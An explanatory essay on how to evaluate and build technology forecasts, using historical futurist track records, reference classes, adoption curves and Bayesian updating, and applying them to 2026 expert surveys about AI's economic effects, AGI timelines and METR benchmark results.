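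Vague wording causes most of this trouble. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's article questioned the decision. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth only 12 years after the forecast, but hardly anyone has travelled in space since, so whether Heinlein was right depends on what he meant by having space travel. Of the forecasts Mullins's team checked, 41% needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation. One forecast from 1964 was that soldiers would have lightweight rocket weapons by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

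Futurists get higher scores when they grade their own predictions. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his were right, but Luu checked a list that a colleague of Kurzweil's had cited to support that claim and found that 7% were. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, reports about 67% accuracy for its author, some colleagues and the magazine editor Ed Cornish, well above the figure that Albright's independent judges gave Kahn and Wiener.

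A success rate also depends on how hard the predictions were. Luu notes that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as his prediction that the economy would not collapse. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought Kahn and Wiener's innovations were, so it is hard to say whether their 45% success rate was good.

### Choosing a reference class

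A forecaster should find out how often similar technologies succeeded before considering what is special about a new one. The reference class, the set of comparable past cases, has to include failures and technologies that succeeded with little publicity. Suppose that out of 40 promising technologies, 10 became famous successes, 6 were quiet successes and 24 failed. A forecaster who looks only at the famous successes gets a success rate of 100%. One who adds the failures but forgets the quiet successes gets 29% (10 out of 34). The correct rate is 40% (16 out of 40).

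The safest source for a reference class is a list made before the outcomes were clear, like Kahn and Wiener's. Steam, electricity and computers are not a fair reference class for AI, because historians study them as successes. Gartner's charts are not ideal either, since they probably leave out many technologies that spread quietly.

A forecast about AI may fit more than one reference class. AI is a computing technology, and 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing and communications were right. A forecast of AI's effect on GDP is also a long-term economic forecast, and only 19% of those in Mullins's study were right. A forecaster can use the first figure as a starting point for estimating whether an AI technology will arrive, and the second for estimating whether a published forecast of its economic effect will be right. Both figures come from small samples of old forecasts, so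 good evidence about AI itself should change the estimate substantially.

### Separate forecasts for each link

The futurist Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that telephone lines would become cheaper, but concluded that homes would have many of them. People bought mobile phones instead. Luu points out that Dixon had expected mobile phones to spread even faster than they did. Dixon's mistake about how people would respond to cheaper lines is easier to notice when that forecast is separate from the forecast of cost.

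For AI, a forecaster can make separate predictions about capability, dependable products, adoption, intensity of use, reorganisation and output. Each needs a date, a measure and a probability that assumes the previous step has happened. Here is a shortened example for accounting:

- There is a 90% chance that by 2030 AI will prepare ordinary tax returns with fewer errors than accountants make.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that by 2032 most accounting firms will use it for most of their returns.
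- If they do, there is a 50% chance that by 2034 output per hour in accounting will be at least 10% higher than in 2026.

The chance that all three will happen is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27%. If output per hour has barely changed by 2034, readers can find out which step failed. In an earlier study, Mullins warned against forecasts without dates, measures or events that anyone can test, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

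Reviewers disagree about how much specialists can help. Wise found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy. Luu found that the best predictors knew their subject very well. Among them were the Microsoft executives who foresaw in the 1990s that the web browser would become a platform for other software. But Luu chose these predictors from memory because they had been right. Microsoft's later chief executive, Steve Ballmer, was just as well informed but said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share. Wise's evidence is better on this point because it does not start from successful predictors. Specialists can still explain what a hospital or bank would have to change, but past trends are a better guide to how long those changes will take.

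### One eventual gain on two timetables

Suppose AI will eventually raise productivity by 6.8%, the ten-year gain that Aghion and Bunel calculated, and that 10% of firms have adopted it so far. If adoption follows a logistic curve and all firms adopt it in the end, the share of firms using AI after t years is:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−4.39t/T))

T is the number of years adoption takes to go from 10% to 90%. The simplest assumption is that gains rise in proportion to adoption, A(t), so the gain from now on is 6.8% × (A(t) − 0.10). The table compares T = 10 with T = 25.

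| Years from now | Adoption if T = 10 | Gain if T = 10 | Adoption if T = 25 | Gain if T = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2.7% | 21% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 5.4% | 39% | 2.0% |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 6.1% | 90% | 5.4% |

Two forecasters who agree completely about what AI can eventually do may still make five-year forecasts that differ by a factor of more than three, even though their 25-year forecasts are almost the same. Someone who expects 2.7% in five years and sees 0.8% might wrongly conclude that AI has failed.

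Gains may not follow adoption so closely. Firms often use a new tool lightly at first and spend money on reorganising before they benefit, so early gains could be smaller than in the table. If half of firms have adopted AI after five years but use it only half as much as they eventually will, the total gain by then is 6.8% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.7%, including any gain from before the five years began. Early gains could also be larger if the firms that benefit most adopt AI first.

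### Early signs and revisions

A forecaster should decide in advance which early signs would distinguish the possible outcomes. In this example, 21% of firms would use AI after two years on the fast timetable and 14% on the slow one. Suppose the forecaster gives the fast timetable a 30% chance and plans to check a survey after two years. Surveys are imprecise, so the forecaster estimates that the result has a 60% chance of being 18% or higher if adoption is fast, and a 10% chance if it is slow. If the survey does find at least 18%, the chance of fast adoption rises to:

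(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

If the survey finds less than 18%, the chance falls to 16%. The average forecast for the gain after five years starts at 1.3%, then rises to 2.2% if the survey finds 18% or more and falls to 1.1% if it finds less. A forecaster who revises only after good news will end up too optimistic.

How much workers use AI is another useful sign. Karger and colleagues asked economists what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answers were 8% if AI progress is slow, 13% if it is moderate and 24% if it is rapid. The estimate for 2024 was about 3%. Regular surveys of working hours could show well before 2030 which forecast is closest.

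Revising a forecast's date does not fix a wrong method. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than his original deadline. Revisions in both directions are a better sign that a forecaster is responding to evidence. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly AI that can do most of the work people do) in 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. It also warns that a group's average forecast can change just because new people have joined.

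### The risk of always marking forecasts down

Because so many forecasts overshoot, a forecaster can do well by discounting every bold claim. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme predictions. But Luu points out that Caplan's approach will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of raising output by 1% over twenty years and a 10% chance of raising it by 50%. The median forecast is 1%, but the average is:

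0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

The unlikely outcome accounts for 5 of those 5.9 points. If one of ten such technologies has the large effect, a forecaster who predicts 1% every time will be right about the other nine, but the one they miss will add more than five times as much as those nine combined.

The median is more useful to someone who wants to know what will probably happen, such as a firm planning next year's hiring. The average is more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for the possible outcomes. However, the average depends heavily on the probability of the large effect, which is hard to estimate. If that probability is 2% instead of 10%, the average falls from 5.9% to about 2%. A forecaster should therefore publish the probability along with the median and the average.

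Researchers can score such probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one of the ten technologies has the large effect, a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance gets an average score of 0.09, one who ruled out a large effect every time gets 0.10, and one who gave each a 30% chance gets 0.13. Always ruling out a large effect therefore scores better than the 30% forecast and almost as well as the correct 10% forecast, so it would take many forecasts to distinguish a forecaster who always says no from one who gives the right probability.

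*Futurism's Track Record* suggests that well-informed opinion has almost always greatly underestimated what would become technically possible, while futurists judged this better but were often too optimistic about dates. This is one reader's impression from many old predictions, not a count. The pattern suggests discounting forecasts of dates and economic effects more heavily than forecasts of what AI will eventually be able to do.

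### Forecasts from 2026 that researchers can score later

The survey by Karger and colleagues, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, includes precise forecasts by 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The table shows the median answers.

| Question about the United States | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
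|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| TFP growth a year, five years to 2030 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work, start of 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

All three groups gave the same median forecast for GDP growth up to 2029, so actual growth will not show which group forecasts best. The share of adults in the labour force, which was 62.6% in January 2025, is a better test. The medians also hide a lot of uncertainty. When the researchers combined the economists' individual forecasts, the 80% range for GDP growth up to 2029 ran from 0.7% to 4.6% a year. In the rapid scenario, it ran from 1.2% to 6.4%.

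The economists' answers about labour productivity also show how a median can be lower than an average. For 2030, their median forecasts of annual growth were 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.5% if it is moderate and 3.2% if it is rapid. The average of these forecasts, weighted by the average probabilities the economists gave the three scenarios (39%, 47% and 14%), is 2.4%, but their median overall forecast was 2.0%. The gap is not necessarily a mistake, because medians do not have to add up in this way. But some economists may have been thinking mainly of the slow scenario when they gave their overall forecast.

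Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3%) completed the survey, which took about eight hours on average. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, but people willing to spend that long on the subject may have unusual views about AI.

The forecasts for rapid progress are harder to score, because a panel of experts would first have to judge which of the three scenarios fits best. Even a world with less progress than the slow scenario describes would count as slow. Questions about what a panel will decide are also easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of a regular survey of AI experts, needed a correction after critics found such an error.

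The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in its regular survey in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), which readers can easily miss when a headline gives just the date.

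The same survey asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, which includes electricity, 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because this comparison excludes new panel members, they cannot explain the increases. But the forecasts will be difficult to score in 2040 because people will still disagree about how to compare AI with electricity.

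*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that in the institute's surveys that spring, about 80% of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. This forecast is also hard to score, because the same world could look unchanged to a plumber and very different to a programmer.

One forecast can be checked at the end of December 2026. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete by then with 80% success on METR's benchmark, which measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, and more than seven months before the forecast date, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's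 Mythos model. Both medians will probably prove too low.
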